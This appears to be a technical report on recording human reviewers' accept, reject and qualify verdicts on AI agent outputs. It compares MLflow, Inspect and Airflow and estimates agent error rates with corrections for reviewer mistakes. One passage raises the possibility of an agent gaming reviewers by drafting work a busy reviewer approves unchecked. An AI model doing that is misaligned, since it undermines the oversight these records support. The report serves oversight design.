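# Structured human feedback records for overseeing AI agents, and their use in training and evaluation

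## What a structured feedback record is

A structured feedback record is a stored human judgment on one identified output or action of an AI system, together with who made the judgment, when and why. Such records matter most for AI agents, programs in which a language model decides on steps and carries them out through other software, with little or no human intervention at each step. Agents answer customers, change files and issue payments, and many organisations want a person to review some of that work before it takes effect. What anyone can later learn from that person's decision depends on how the organisation stores it.

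Take an agent that handles returns for a shop. A customer bought an item on sale for $79.99 and sends it back. The agent checks the return window correctly, then drafts a refund of $129.99, the list price. The mistake comes from Microsoft's *Build active learning from human feedback*, a training page built around a sample company, where returns of discounted goods make up 18% of the proposals that reviewers reject. A reviewer can accept the draft, reject it, or qualify it, here by accepting it with the lower amount. Each choice would leave a different record:

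| Field | If the reviewer accepts | If the reviewer rejects | If the reviewer qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record number | 101 | 102 | 103 |
| Task | Return 5512 | Return 5512 | Return 5512 |
| Exact output version | Draft 1, refund $129.99 | Draft 1, refund $129.99 | Draft 1, refund $129.99 |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject | Qualify: pay $79.99 |
| Reason code | None | Incorrect calculation | Incorrect calculation |
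| Comment | None | "Sale item, please redo" | "Customer paid $79.99, not list price" |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 17 | Reviewer 17 | Reviewer 17 |
| Time | 14 May, 10:02 | 14 May, 10:02 | 14 May, 10:02 |
| Earlier record replaced | None | None | None |

In the first column the reviewer has missed the error, as reviewers sometimes do, and somebody will have to correct that record later.

### Typed, additive and linked to a task

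The record is typed, meaning that every field except the comment has a fixed format or set of values. A manager can therefore count the refunds that reviewers rejected in May for wrong arithmetic. If the same judgments were in a chat channel, someone would first have to decide whether a message like "hmm, wasn't this on sale?" is a verdict.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried that sorting on real conversations with chatbots. They labelled 443 user messages as praise, one of four kinds of complaint, or no feedback. On the conversations that two of them labelled separately, they agreed with a kappa of 0.60 on the six labels and 0.70 on the simpler question of whether a message held feedback (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, found only 36% of the messages that held feedback, even with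 the better of two prompts. A current model would probably find more, but it cannot settle cases on which two careful readers differ. A few messages fit no single label, such as "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step".

Reviewers can fill in fixed fields quickly. Microsoft estimates that choosing a rejection reason from a dropdown takes three seconds. The list can't capture reasons it has no code for, so the record also includes a comment field.

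A reason also makes a verdict more useful to whoever has to fix the work. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model plant errors in good answers to hard questions and write feedback on each error at three levels of detail. Two models then tried to repair the answers. The smaller one succeeded in 49% of cases with no feedback, 60% with a bare notice that something was wrong, 66% with a description of the problem and 81% with instructions for the fix. The larger model's success rate rose from 86% to 90%, 93% and 96% across the same conditions. In the refund case, the three levels of feedback correspond roughly to a bare rejection, a rejection with a reason, and a correction to $79.99. The feedback was simulated, however. It was also ordinary text at every level, so the experiment supports giving more detail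 but doesn't show whether fixed fields convey it better than prose.

The record is also additive, meaning that a correction is added as a new record and the old one is kept. Suppose the reviewer accepted the $129.99 draft, and two days later an accountant finds the receipt. Changing "accept" to "reject" in the database would correct the agent's figures but erase the only evidence that the reviewer missed an error. Instead, the accountant writes record 140, a rejection that names record 101 as the one it replaces. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft protocol from one company for work that people and agents share, applies the same rule to undoing an action. A rollback adds a corrective entry to the log and deletes nothing.

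A sample record in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) also keeps the history of a single decision. The task, on demonstration data, is to tag the cause of an equipment fault. Two candidates have close scores, 0.91 for a faulty sensor and 0.84 for a faulty linkage. A human steward rejects one argument because the evidence excludes that serial number, adds another (replacing the sensor had not cured the fault) and authorises the linkage tag. The record gives each of these three steps a number, an actor and a reason, so anyone who later doubts the tag can see how it was decided. It also includes the scores before and after the review, which show that the sensor's score fell to −1.02 and the linkage's did not change.

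The third property is the link to a task, specifically to one version of its output. Say the reviewer qualifies the refund to $79.99, and the customer then writes that there were two items in the parcel. The agent redrafts the refund at $159.98. If the verdict is linked only to "Return 5512", it appears to cover a sum that nobody has approved. Each stored output must already have a unique identifier, and Shahid and colleagues therefore add two optional ones. One identifies the thing being revised, such as this customer's refund, and stays the same through every revision. The other is derived from a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the content and that changes whenever the content does. With both, a later reader can tell whether the refund that went out is the one the reviewer saw.

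Work can change after a reviewer approves it, a problem software developers faced long before AI agents. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an author may add more code after a reviewer approves a proposed set of changes. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* describes a setting that dismisses the approval when a new commit modifies the code, so the reviewer has to look again. A decision can also be matched to the wrong action. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes a default mode in which a reviewer answers several pending actions with a list of decisions in the same order. A newer mode, which LangChain recommends for new agents, matches each decision to its action by an identifier.

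### Three verdicts under many names

Accept, reject and qualify describe in general terms what reviewers do, but no standard defines them. There is no standard even for how agents should log their own activity, according to *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's proposal to the body that sets internet standards. The proposal has an optional field for human overrides, but it records the reason for an override as free text, so an auditor could read the reasons but not easily count them.

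Existing systems use different terms for the responses a reviewer can give. LangChain lets reviewers approve, edit, reject or respond. Anthropic's developer guide to approvals for Claude agents has two basic responses, allow and deny, and builds several others on them, including "approve with changes", "approve and remember" and "suggest alternative". GitHub reviewers can approve, comment or request changes, and Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* lets them approve, reject or request changes.

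These names don't have exact equivalents across tools. An edit in LangChain runs the changed action immediately, so it is an acceptance with changes. A request for changes on GitHub sends the work back and can be set to block it until the same reviewer approves, which is closer to a rejection with instructions. If both are recorded as "qualify", the totals for the two tools aren't comparable.

Qualify is the hardest verdict to interpret, even within one system. Suppose a reviewer accepts 80 of 100 refund drafts, rejects 5 and qualifies 15. The agent's error rate is 5% if qualified drafts count as sound and 20% if they count as faulty. Neither rule is right for every case, because people sometimes change an agent's work for reasons that have little to do with error. The reviewer who cuts the refund to $79.99 is correcting a mistake. But in an example from Shahid and colleagues, a reviewer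 changes the size of a credit as a goodwill adjustment, and the agent may have applied the policy correctly.

The protocol tries to separate the cases with an optional flag that marks whether the human kept the agent's decision and refined its expression, or replaced the decision. Many refinements suggest that the agent decides well but words things badly, while many substitutions suggest poor judgment. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. In the protocol's sample record, a reviewer makes the tone of a customer letter warmer and also adds the sentence "I have also requested a goodwill credit for your account." The flag marks the decision as preserved, but another reader could fairly call the credit a new decision. Changing the refund from $129.99 to $79.99 is similarly ambiguous, because the decision is the same if it means whether to grant a refund and different if it means how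 much to pay.

An edit can also create a mismatch in the trace, the stored log of an agent run's inputs, steps, tool calls and outputs. The agent's message still contains the call for $129.99, but the result is for a payment of $79.99. By default, LangChain puts a note before the result telling the model that a human replaced the call on purpose and that it should not send the original again.

### Deliberate and inferred verdicts

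Software can also infer a verdict from a reviewer's behaviour, even when the reviewer didn't mean to give one. If the reviewer leaves the agent's draft in the queue and types a refund by hand, a program might log a rejection, though the reviewer may never have opened the draft. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), which governs how software connected to a language model asks users for input, defines three responses: accept, decline and cancel. Cancel means the user made no explicit choice, for example because they closed the window or pressed Escape, or because the page failed to load. A system that stored cancellations as "decline" would record a failed page load as a human objection.

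Inferred verdicts are attractive because they are plentiful and require no effort from the user. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings lower users' satisfaction, and uses mouse movement and eye tracking instead. Longer forms also put people off, a familiar trade-off between detail and response rate. In Microsoft's illustrative figures for a sample company, 42% of customers answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down question, compared with 8% for an earlier version that asked for one to five stars and an explanation.

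Feedback inferred from users' behaviour can be wrong because the behaviour may have another cause. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, and on inspection, users were often praising a model for not refusing something it should have refused. A system that treated this praise as a sign of quality would have learned to comply with requests it should refuse.

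Microsoft calls a manager's approval "implicit" feedback and a customer's rating "explicit", but this report counts both as deliberate verdicts because a person chose to give them.

### What the records are for

The simplest use of verdicts is as an error signal. For example, a team that sees many "incorrect calculation" verdicts on discounted returns can change the agent's instructions.

The same verdicts can serve as a trust signal, used to decide how much the agent may do without review. Shahid and colleagues describe three stages, starting with a shadow mode that records the agent's output without delivering it, followed by a trial mode in which people review everything, and then a production mode in which local policy determines what they review. Under their sample rule, an agent advances only after a minimum number of tasks, with no critical incidents, rejections and overrides below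 set limits, and a human's signature. "Approve and remember" in Anthropic's guide grants trust much faster, since a single approval can let all matching actions skip the prompt from then on.

Records can also be used in evaluations, which test an AI system by giving it an input and grading its output. In Microsoft's example, a company turns about 100 rejections a month into test cases, each with the customer's request, the rejected proposal and the correct action. It uses only rejections that have a specific reason code or a comment longer than 20 characters. Before release, any new instructions for the agent must pass these tests, including the one based on the $129.99 refund.

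Automated judges, which are language models that score another model's output, now do much of the grading. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends calibrating them against human graders. Results from Don-Yehiya and colleagues support this advice by showing that an automated judge overlooks at least some of what people notice in a model's work. The researchers selected planted errors that the larger model could repair only with feedback, and asked a strong judge to compare the repaired answer with the failed attempt. The judge preferred the repaired answer in just 55% of cases. On real user conversations the figure was 34%, though there the automatic check of which answer had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human readers.

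The last use is training. Reinforcement learning has a model produce outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score is called the reward. An acceptance might get a reward of 1 and a rejection 0, but it is unclear what reward a qualified refund should get.

All four uses depend on how far a verdict can be trusted, and the sources disagree about this. Microsoft treats approved proposals as correct and rejected ones as incorrect. Shahid and colleagues warn against automatically taking overrides as ground truth, because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed. Their warning is safer to follow, since Microsoft's rule would count the $50 overpayment in record 101 as correct.

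Hospitals, translators, software teams and AI companies have all produced evidence on two questions about these records. The first is whether structure improves oversight compared with informal annotation, the free-form comments and chat messages that people write anyway. A dropdown makes reasons easy to count, but a count of hasty choices may be less useful than a few careful sentences. The second is whether the records can safely be used in evaluation or training. An agent rewarded for every acceptance has as much reason to draft refunds that a busy reviewer will approve without checking carefully as it has to draft correct ones.

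## How MLflow, Inspect and Airflow store human verdicts

MLflow, Inspect and Airflow are open-source programs that can store human verdicts on AI output. MLflow logs and evaluates AI applications, Inspect runs tests on models, and Airflow schedules chains of data-processing tasks, some of which now contain agents. None of them has exactly the record from the refund example. Each can hold most of it but can also lose parts, and a team might not notice until somebody asks for them.

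### MLflow's feedback object

MLflow attaches judgments to traces. MLflow's *Feedback Concepts* lists the fields of a feedback object, which could hold the rejected refund like this:

| Field | What it holds | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| name | The quality under review | "refund_review" |
| value | The judgment: a number, text, true or false, or several of these together | "reject" |
| rationale | An explanation in free text | "Customer paid $79.99, not list price" |
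| source | A type (human, automated judge or code) and an identifier | Human, reviewer 17 |
| trace_id | The agent's run | The run for return 5512 |
| span_id | Optional: one step of the run | The step that calculated the amount |
| create_time_ms, last_update_time_ms | Times of creation and last change | 14 May, 10:02 for both |
| metadata | Optional extra labels | Reason code: incorrect calculation |
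| error | Optional: why a judgment failed, for example because an automated judge hit a usage limit | Empty |

The span identifier is useful for agents because their runs can have dozens of steps, and it ties a verdict to one of them. If an agent found the right receipt but then used the wrong price, a reviewer can attach the rejection to the calculation step so that a developer knows where to look.

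MLflow's value field accepts any text, so reviewers can enter "reject", "Rejected" and "no", and a program that tallies them later will count them as three different verdicts. There is also no field for a reason code. A team can put one in the metadata, but has to enforce the list of allowed codes itself. If a program logs feedback without naming a source, MLflow records it as the result of code, so human verdicts logged this way would be mixed in with automated checks.

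MLflow stores the right answer in a separate record called an expectation. According to Databricks' *Collect feedback and build datasets*, feedback evaluates what the application produced, while an expectation defines the correct output. For the refund, the feedback is "reject" and the expectation is $79.99. A test case needs the expectation because "reject" alone doesn't show what the agent should have drafted. A qualified verdict contains both kinds of information, so MLflow stores it as two records that share a trace, unless the team puts the verdict and the amount in a single value.

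Recent versions of MLflow also have an issue reference, which links a trace to a known problem such as "discount ignored". MLflow checks issue references more strictly than feedback. It rejects an issue name that doesn't match the issue's identifier, and it requires any step cited as evidence to exist in the trace. Issue references might work better than metadata for a team that wants a controlled list of reasons.

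### One correction in MLflow

In MLflow's example of a correction, an automated judge scores an answer 0.6 for relevance and explains that the response partially addresses the question. A human reviewer disagrees and calls override_feedback with a score of 0.9. The function fetches the judge's record and checks that it is feedback. It then builds a new record, copying the name and span from the old one and taking the score, rationale and source from the reviewer. The new record's "overrides" field contains the old record's identifier. When MLflow saves the new record, it marks the old one invalid but otherwise leaves it unchanged.

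According to the documentation, keeping the judge's mistake is useful because developers may later want to tune the judge on it. The same mechanism would suit the accountant's correction of record 101.

Two other functions don't keep the original verdict. The update_assessment function changes the record in place, so if "accept" becomes "reject", the only sign of the change is the time of the last update. The delete_assessment function removes the record. Whether MLflow keeps a history therefore depends on which function a programmer uses.

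Expectations don't offer this choice, because the override function works only on feedback. MLflow's example of correcting an expectation changes the expected answer from 42 to 43 in place. This is a weakness for evaluation. If someone changes an expected answer between two test runs, an agent's score can change even though the agent hasn't, and the record won't contain the old answer that would explain the difference.

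The override function also doesn't check whether somebody has already overridden the record. Two reviewers who correct the same mistake at about the same time can each create a valid replacement, and the replacements may disagree.

### Score edits in Inspect

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running evaluations. Each run produces a log file with the test cases, the model's outputs and the scores, which often come from an automated judge. Humans record their verdicts by correcting these scores. In an example in UK AISI's *Log Files*, a reviewer finds a bug in the judge and uses the `edit_score` function to change one test case's score to 0.95. Inspect stores the new score with an explanation, the author of the edit and the reason for it. It keeps the original score and all later edits in the score's history, and also adds each edit to the test case's event log.

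Inspect then recomputes the totals. If a judge passed 150 of 200 refund cases and a reviewer changes six failures to passes, the reported accuracy rises from 75% to 78%. Anyone can recompute the original 75% from the first entry in each score's history. A reviewer with many edits to make can postpone the recalculation, but the totals won't match the individual scores until it runs.

A bigger limitation is that edit_score captures only disagreement, because a reviewer who agrees with a score has nothing to edit. If the refund log has six edits, the reviewer may have checked all 200 cases, which would give the judge an error rate of 3%, or only 20 cases, which would give it a rate of 30%. Inspect also lets reviewers tag a whole log, for example by replacing "needs_qa" with "qa_passed", and it keeps an append-only list of those changes with authors and reasons. But the tag covers the whole run,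 so it can't show which cases somebody read.

If an edit to an Inspect score includes metadata, it replaces all the earlier metadata, which might include the judge's reasons or its full grading transcript. The earlier metadata remains in the history, but a program that reads only the current score won't find it. UK AISI's guide shows how to merge the old and new metadata by hand.

Developers face a similar choice when they rescore a whole log, for instance with a better judge. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes an append mode, the default, which adds the new scores alongside the old ones, so anyone who opens the file later has to know which scores count. Overwrite mode replaces the old scores and presumably deletes their edit histories too, since Inspect stores each history inside its score. The rescoring command normally writes its results to a new file and changes the original only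 if the user asks.

All these histories depend on the file staying intact. An edit changes a copy in memory, and a separate function then saves that copy, by default over the original file. The same function will save any other change, including a score that someone altered directly without giving a name or reason. In its advice on logs from other people, UK AISI writes, "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it".

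### Review rounds in Airflow

Airflow's review step comes closest to accept, reject and qualify. Suppose the refund agent runs as an Airflow task and drafts a refund of $129.99. Airflow stores the draft as output 1 and waits for a reviewer. If the reviewer approves the draft, it goes on to the next task, and if they reject it, the task fails. The reviewer can also request changes by writing a comment such as "customer paid $79.99". Airflow stores this verdict as "changes_requested", and the agent drafts output 2, which needs its own verdict.

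In Apache Airflow, a reviewer sees at most five outputs by default. If the reviewer requests changes to the fifth, the task fails without another attempt by the agent. A team can also set a time limit for the whole review. Reaching the output limit and running out of time each have their own status, so an expired review doesn't look like a human rejection.

The final status can still mislead. If the reviewer approves the corrected refund, Airflow shows the review as approved, and a manager who counts only final statuses will count a success for the agent even though its first draft was $50 too high. Airflow keeps each output and comment under its own number, so an analyst who reads them can see that the reviewer sent output 1 back for changes.

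Those stored values don't include the reviewer's name or the time of the verdict, but Airflow's general record of requests to people has fields for who responded and when. In current versions every review round is such a request, so a team could probably join the two records, though it would have to do that itself.

The most serious problem is that Airflow keeps the outputs and comments in XComs, small stores that tasks normally use to pass data to each other. According to Apache Airflow's *XComs*, Airflow clears them whenever it retries a failed task. A rejection makes the task fail, so if the team has allowed retries, the retry can erase the rejected draft and the comments on it, while approved drafts survive. For example, if people rejected ten first attempts in 100 refund reviews and approved all ten after a retry, the XComs would show 100 approvals and no rejections.

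Clearing XComs on retry has annoyed Airflow users for other reasons. *WIP Add persist xcom through retry Parameter to Airflow Operators* (Deng, Youell and Murali, 2025) proposed an option to keep XComs across retries so that long tasks wouldn't lose their progress. A broader plan for storing task state has since replaced the proposal. In a comment on it, Jens Scheffler said he expected people would still want a separate copy of each attempt's output for compliance and tracking.

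Airflow's latest release, dated 23 November in Apache Airflow's *apache-airflow-providers-common-ai Changelog* (2026), extends the review step to "durable" tasks. These save an agent's completed steps so that a retry needn't repeat them. With each request for changes, Airflow now also saves a hash of the output that the reviewer read. In the documentation's example, a reviewer asks that a sales summary mention that one product drove most of the growth. If the task then crashes, the retry replays the first draft and applies the comment without asking the reviewer again. If the replayed draft differs from the one the reviewer saw, Airflow asks the reviewer again and drops any comments on later drafts.

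This is the strongest link between a verdict and an exact output in any of the three programs, but it is temporary. Airflow deletes the saved feedback once the reviewer approves, and a retry after a rejection also discards it. The saved feedback helps a task recover from a crash but is of little use to an auditor.

Airflow has a simpler approval step for single model calls, in which the reviewer may edit the output directly. Since October 2026, the edit must fit the format the developer declared. If the task requires a number and the reviewer types "about eighty dollars", the task fails, whereas earlier versions passed the text along. The stricter rule means that a later program can compare the agent's amount with the reviewer's.

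### The three designs compared

| | MLflow | Inspect | Airflow's review step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Any number, text, or true or false | Any score | Approve, reject, changes_requested |
| Link to the output | The run, and optionally one step | One test case in one log file | A numbered output, with a temporary hash in durable tasks |
| Reviewer and reason | Source field and free text | Author and free text | Free-text comment; reviewer's name in another record |
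| History | Survives an override, but not an update or deletion | Survives a score edit, but probably not overwrite mode | Automatic for every round, until a retry |
| Protection against tampering | Little: programs can update and delete records | Little: anyone who can write to the file can change it | Little: refuses a second answer to the same round, but doesn't seal past ones |

MLflow and Inspect each have a function that preserves the history of verdicts, but people have to use it every time. Airflow has a rule that keeps each round, but the rule applies only until the attempt ends.

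A hash chain is a common way to make tampering visible. Each new record includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone later changes record 101, it no longer matches the fingerprint in record 102. The chain can't prevent the change, and a person who controls the whole database could recompute every later fingerprint, so the organisation must also regularly copy the newest fingerprint somewhere that person can't edit.

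### A minimal schema

A store for all three verdicts needs few fields beyond those in the refund example:

| Field | Content | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| record_id | A unique number | The store assigns it and never reuses it |
| task_id | The task, such as return 5512 | Required |
| output_hash | Fingerprint of the exact output | Required |
| verdict | accept, reject or qualify | Required |
| change | The corrected output or the condition | Required for qualify, empty otherwise |
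| reason_code | A code from the current list | Required for reject and qualify |
| reason_list | Version of that list | Required with a code |
| comment | Free text | Optional |
| reviewer | An identifier | Required |
| time | Date and time | The store sets it |
| replaces | Numbers of earlier records | Only records on the same output; usually empty |

Programs can add records but can't change them. The store therefore has no status field to update, and it computes the current status of an output from its records. Call the set of all records on one output *R*. The current records are those in *R* that no other record in *R* replaces:

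*C* = { *r* in *R* : no *s* in *R* lists *r* under "replaces" }

If *C* is empty, nobody has reviewed the output. If all records in *C* have the same verdict (and, for qualify, the same change), that verdict is the status. Otherwise the status is "disputed". Since a record can replace only earlier ones, the newest record always belongs to *C*, so a reviewed output can't become "unreviewed" again.

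The $129.99 draft could go through these steps:

| Record | Time | Verdict | Replaces | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 14 May, 10:02 | Accept | None | Accept |
| 140 | 16 May, 9:15 | Reject | 101 | Reject |
| 143 | 16 May, 9:20 | Qualify: pay $79.99 | 101 | Disputed |
| 150 | 17 May, 11:00 | Qualify: pay $79.99 | 140, 143 | Qualify |

The shop manager who saved record 143 had opened the case before the accountant saved record 140, so the manager corrected an acceptance that was no longer current. A simpler rule, "the latest record wins", would have shown "qualify" at 9:20 and hidden the disagreement. Under the rule above, someone has to settle the disagreement, which was done here with record 150, replacing both. MLflow's "overrides" field holds only one identifier, so settling the same dispute there would take two new records.

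The chain also shows what the status was at an earlier date. Leaving out everything after 15 May gives the status "accept", which explains why the shop paid out $129.99. A second reviewer giving an independent opinion leaves "replaces" empty, so any disagreement with the first reviewer appears as a dispute instead of a correction.

### When the list of reasons changes

Reason codes are useful for counting only while their meaning stays the same. Suppose in July the shop splits "incorrect calculation" into "discount ignored" and "wrong quantity", but leaves the old code available. Reviewers chose the old code 30 times in June. In July they choose it four times, "discount ignored" 16 times and "wrong quantity" 11 times. A chart of the old code shows a drop from 30 to 4, although calculation errors rose from 30 to 31.

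An analyst can tell from the version number in the schema that the list has changed. The shop also needs a table that assigns each new code to its old parent, so that the July figures add up to 31. The table can't be used to divide June's 30 records between the new codes. That requires rereading the comments and drafts, which is a good reason to keep both. Retired codes should not be reused, because giving one a new meaning would corrupt the old counts. Even with a stable list, the counts are unreliable if reviewers pick codes carelessly.

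The software's record formats also change. A 2025 version of MLflow's code had feedback and expectations but no issue references. Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review For Agentic Operators*, a page from April 2026, describes a review record without the current field that shows whether the task is paused. Additions like these leave old records readable. A change like Airflow's October rule on edits is harder to handle, because an analyst comparing edits from before and after that date will be comparing free text with declared formats.

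### When the law requires deletion

An additive store can conflict with privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and Article 5 bars organisations from keeping such data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. Exceptions cover, for example, data that another law requires an organisation to keep or that it needs for legal claims. A refund record can easily contain personal data, such as the customer's name in a comment or an address in the trace, and the reviewer's identifier is also personal data.

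One solution is to keep the drafts, comments and traces in a separate store, and to put only pointers and fingerprints in the permanent record. If the customer asks for erasure, the shop deletes the text and adds an entry stating when and why. Record 101 still shows that reviewer 17 accepted a draft on 14 May, and the hash chain remains valid. However, once the text is deleted, nobody can check whether the verdict was right.

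A fingerprint of a short text such as "refund $79.99" can reveal the text, because anyone can compute fingerprints for thousands of possible amounts and look for a match. Computing each record's fingerprint with its own secret key prevents this, as long as the shop deletes the key together with the text.

Copies are a bigger practical problem. MLflow's *Feedback Collection* recommends building training data from feedback, especially human corrections. Deleting an original comment doesn't remove its copies from training sets or collections of test cases, so the shop needs a list of which records went into which dataset.

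### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets rules on logging and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and education. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. As of December 2026 the rules don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products, and says the delay should give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need.

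In the Act's original 2024 text, Article 12 requires that high-risk systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output.

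These articles give people the power to reject an AI system's work, but they don't explicitly require anyone to store the rejection with a reason. An override might be an event that Article 12 covers, since the logs are supposed to help identify risks. The Act is explicit only about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. Their logs must identify the people who verified each result.

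## From verdicts to an error rate and a trust score: a worked example

In this invented example, a shop's refund agent has drafted 400 refunds, of which reviewers accepted 348, qualified 40 and rejected 12. The apparent error rate is 3% if the shop counts qualified drafts as sound and 13% if it counts them as faulty. Reading the 40 corrections to separate real mistakes from changes of wording takes longer but is better than either rule.

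All of these methods assume that the reviewers were right. But reviewers miss faults and sometimes reject good work, and the shop has to know how often each happens before it can say how often the agent is wrong.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Let *e* be the agent's true error rate, *s* the reviewer sensitivity (the share of faulty drafts that reviewers reject) and *f* the false rejection rate (the share of sound drafts that they reject). Faulty drafts make up a share *e* of the total, and reviewers reject a share *s* of those. Sound drafts make up the remaining 1 − *e*, and reviewers reject a share *f* of those. The overall rejection rate *r* is therefore

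*r* = *es* + *f*(1 − *e*)

Rearranging gives *r* − *f* = *e*(*s* − *f*), and so

*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of faulty drafts and wrongly reject 1% of sound ones. With *r* at 3%, the error rate is 0.02 / 0.39, or about 5.1%, so about 20 of the 400 drafts were faulty. Reviewers caught eight of these, missed twelve, and wrongly rejected four sound drafts. A sensitivity of 0.40 isn't unusually low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

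Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) because the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it. Researchers now apply the formula to automated judges too, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form as above.

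The correction can also lower an estimate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant people in East Africa, of whom 12, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 94% of infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 people without HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the false positive rate was estimated from only 32 people.

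When faults are rare, a small change in *f* greatly changes the estimated error rate. If the refund reviewers never reject sound drafts, the estimate is 7.5%. If they reject 2% of sound drafts, it is 2.6%, and if they reject 3%, it is zero, because mistaken rejections would account for all twelve rejections. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports the same effect in the automated labelling of online content.

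The formula fails when *s* equals *f*, because verdicts don't help distinguish faulty drafts from sound ones if reviewers reject both equally often. When *s* is close to *f*, the result is unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about automated judges. The result can also be negative, as it would be here if *f* were 4%. A negative result means that the assumed rates don't fit the records or that *r* is unusually low by chance.

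The shop must treat qualified drafts the same way in all three rates. If a qualification counts as a rejection, reviewers catch more faulty drafts but also reject more sound ones, for instance when they add a goodwill credit. Suppose they reject or qualify 70% of faulty drafts and 10% of sound ones. The estimated error rate is then (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 5%, almost the same as before. Putting 13% into the formula with the old *s* and *f* would give 31%.

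### Measuring sensitivity with planted faults

To measure sensitivity, the shop needs drafts that it knows are faulty. An accountant makes them by putting a mistake into each of 50 correct drafts, such as the list price in place of the sale price, and mixes them into the review queue. The software must stop planted drafts from being paid and keep their verdicts out of the agent's own figures. If reviewers reject 20 of the 50, *s* is 0.40. To measure *f*, the accountant also adds 200 drafts that are certainly correct, and reviewers reject two of them.

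Fifty drafts are a small sample, so the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is wide, from about 0.28 to 0.54. With *r* and *f* fixed, the error rate is 7.4% at the low end of the interval and 3.8% at the high end.

The other two rates are uncertain as well. Edwards and colleagues give a formula that combines all three sources of uncertainty. For *n* reviewed drafts, *m* planted faults and *k* drafts known to be sound, it is

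variance of *e* = [ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *e*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m* + (1 − *e*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*k* ] / (*s* − *f*)²

In the refund example, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from zero to about 11%. The 400 ordinary reviews contribute 56% of the variance, the 200 sound drafts 34% and the 50 planted faults 10%. The shop would therefore narrow the range more by reviewing more of the agent's work than by planting more faults.

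Accepting a wide range is better than skipping the correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a refined version of this interval in simulations of an automated judge in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The refined interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while an interval around the judge's raw score almost never did.

These calculations assume that reviewers catch planted faults as often as real ones. Airports use the same method on a large scale, with software that adds stored images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. At many airports, screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. By their ratings, 34% looked wrongly placed or showed an unrealistic scenario,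 including 8% of those with weapons added to bags and 65% of those with weapons added to loose items in trays. A screener who learns to recognise fakes can score well without being good at finding weapons, and a refund reviewer could do the same if the planted mistakes are cruder than the agent's own.

The choice of faults also affects the result. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A shop that plants only wrong amounts won't learn whether its reviewers notice a missing item. Customer complaints and audits are better sources of faults than past rejections, which select for faults that reviewers can already see.

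People also miss more faults when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a visual search experiment where cutting the frequency of targets from 50% to 1% raised the share of targets missed from 7% to 30%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among data labelers. If half the drafts in a test are faulty, *s* will probably come out too high and the error rate too low. Lee and colleagues show that the estimator stays unbiased when the test set has a different fault rate from the real work, but only if sensitivity and the false rejection rate stay the same. That is plausible for an automated judge that scores each case separately but doubtful for people, so the shop should spread its planted faults thinly. At one per 50 real drafts, it needs 2,500 real drafts to collect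 50 results.

Planting may make reviewers more alert, which is one reason airports do it. If so, the measured sensitivity may hold only while the planting continues.

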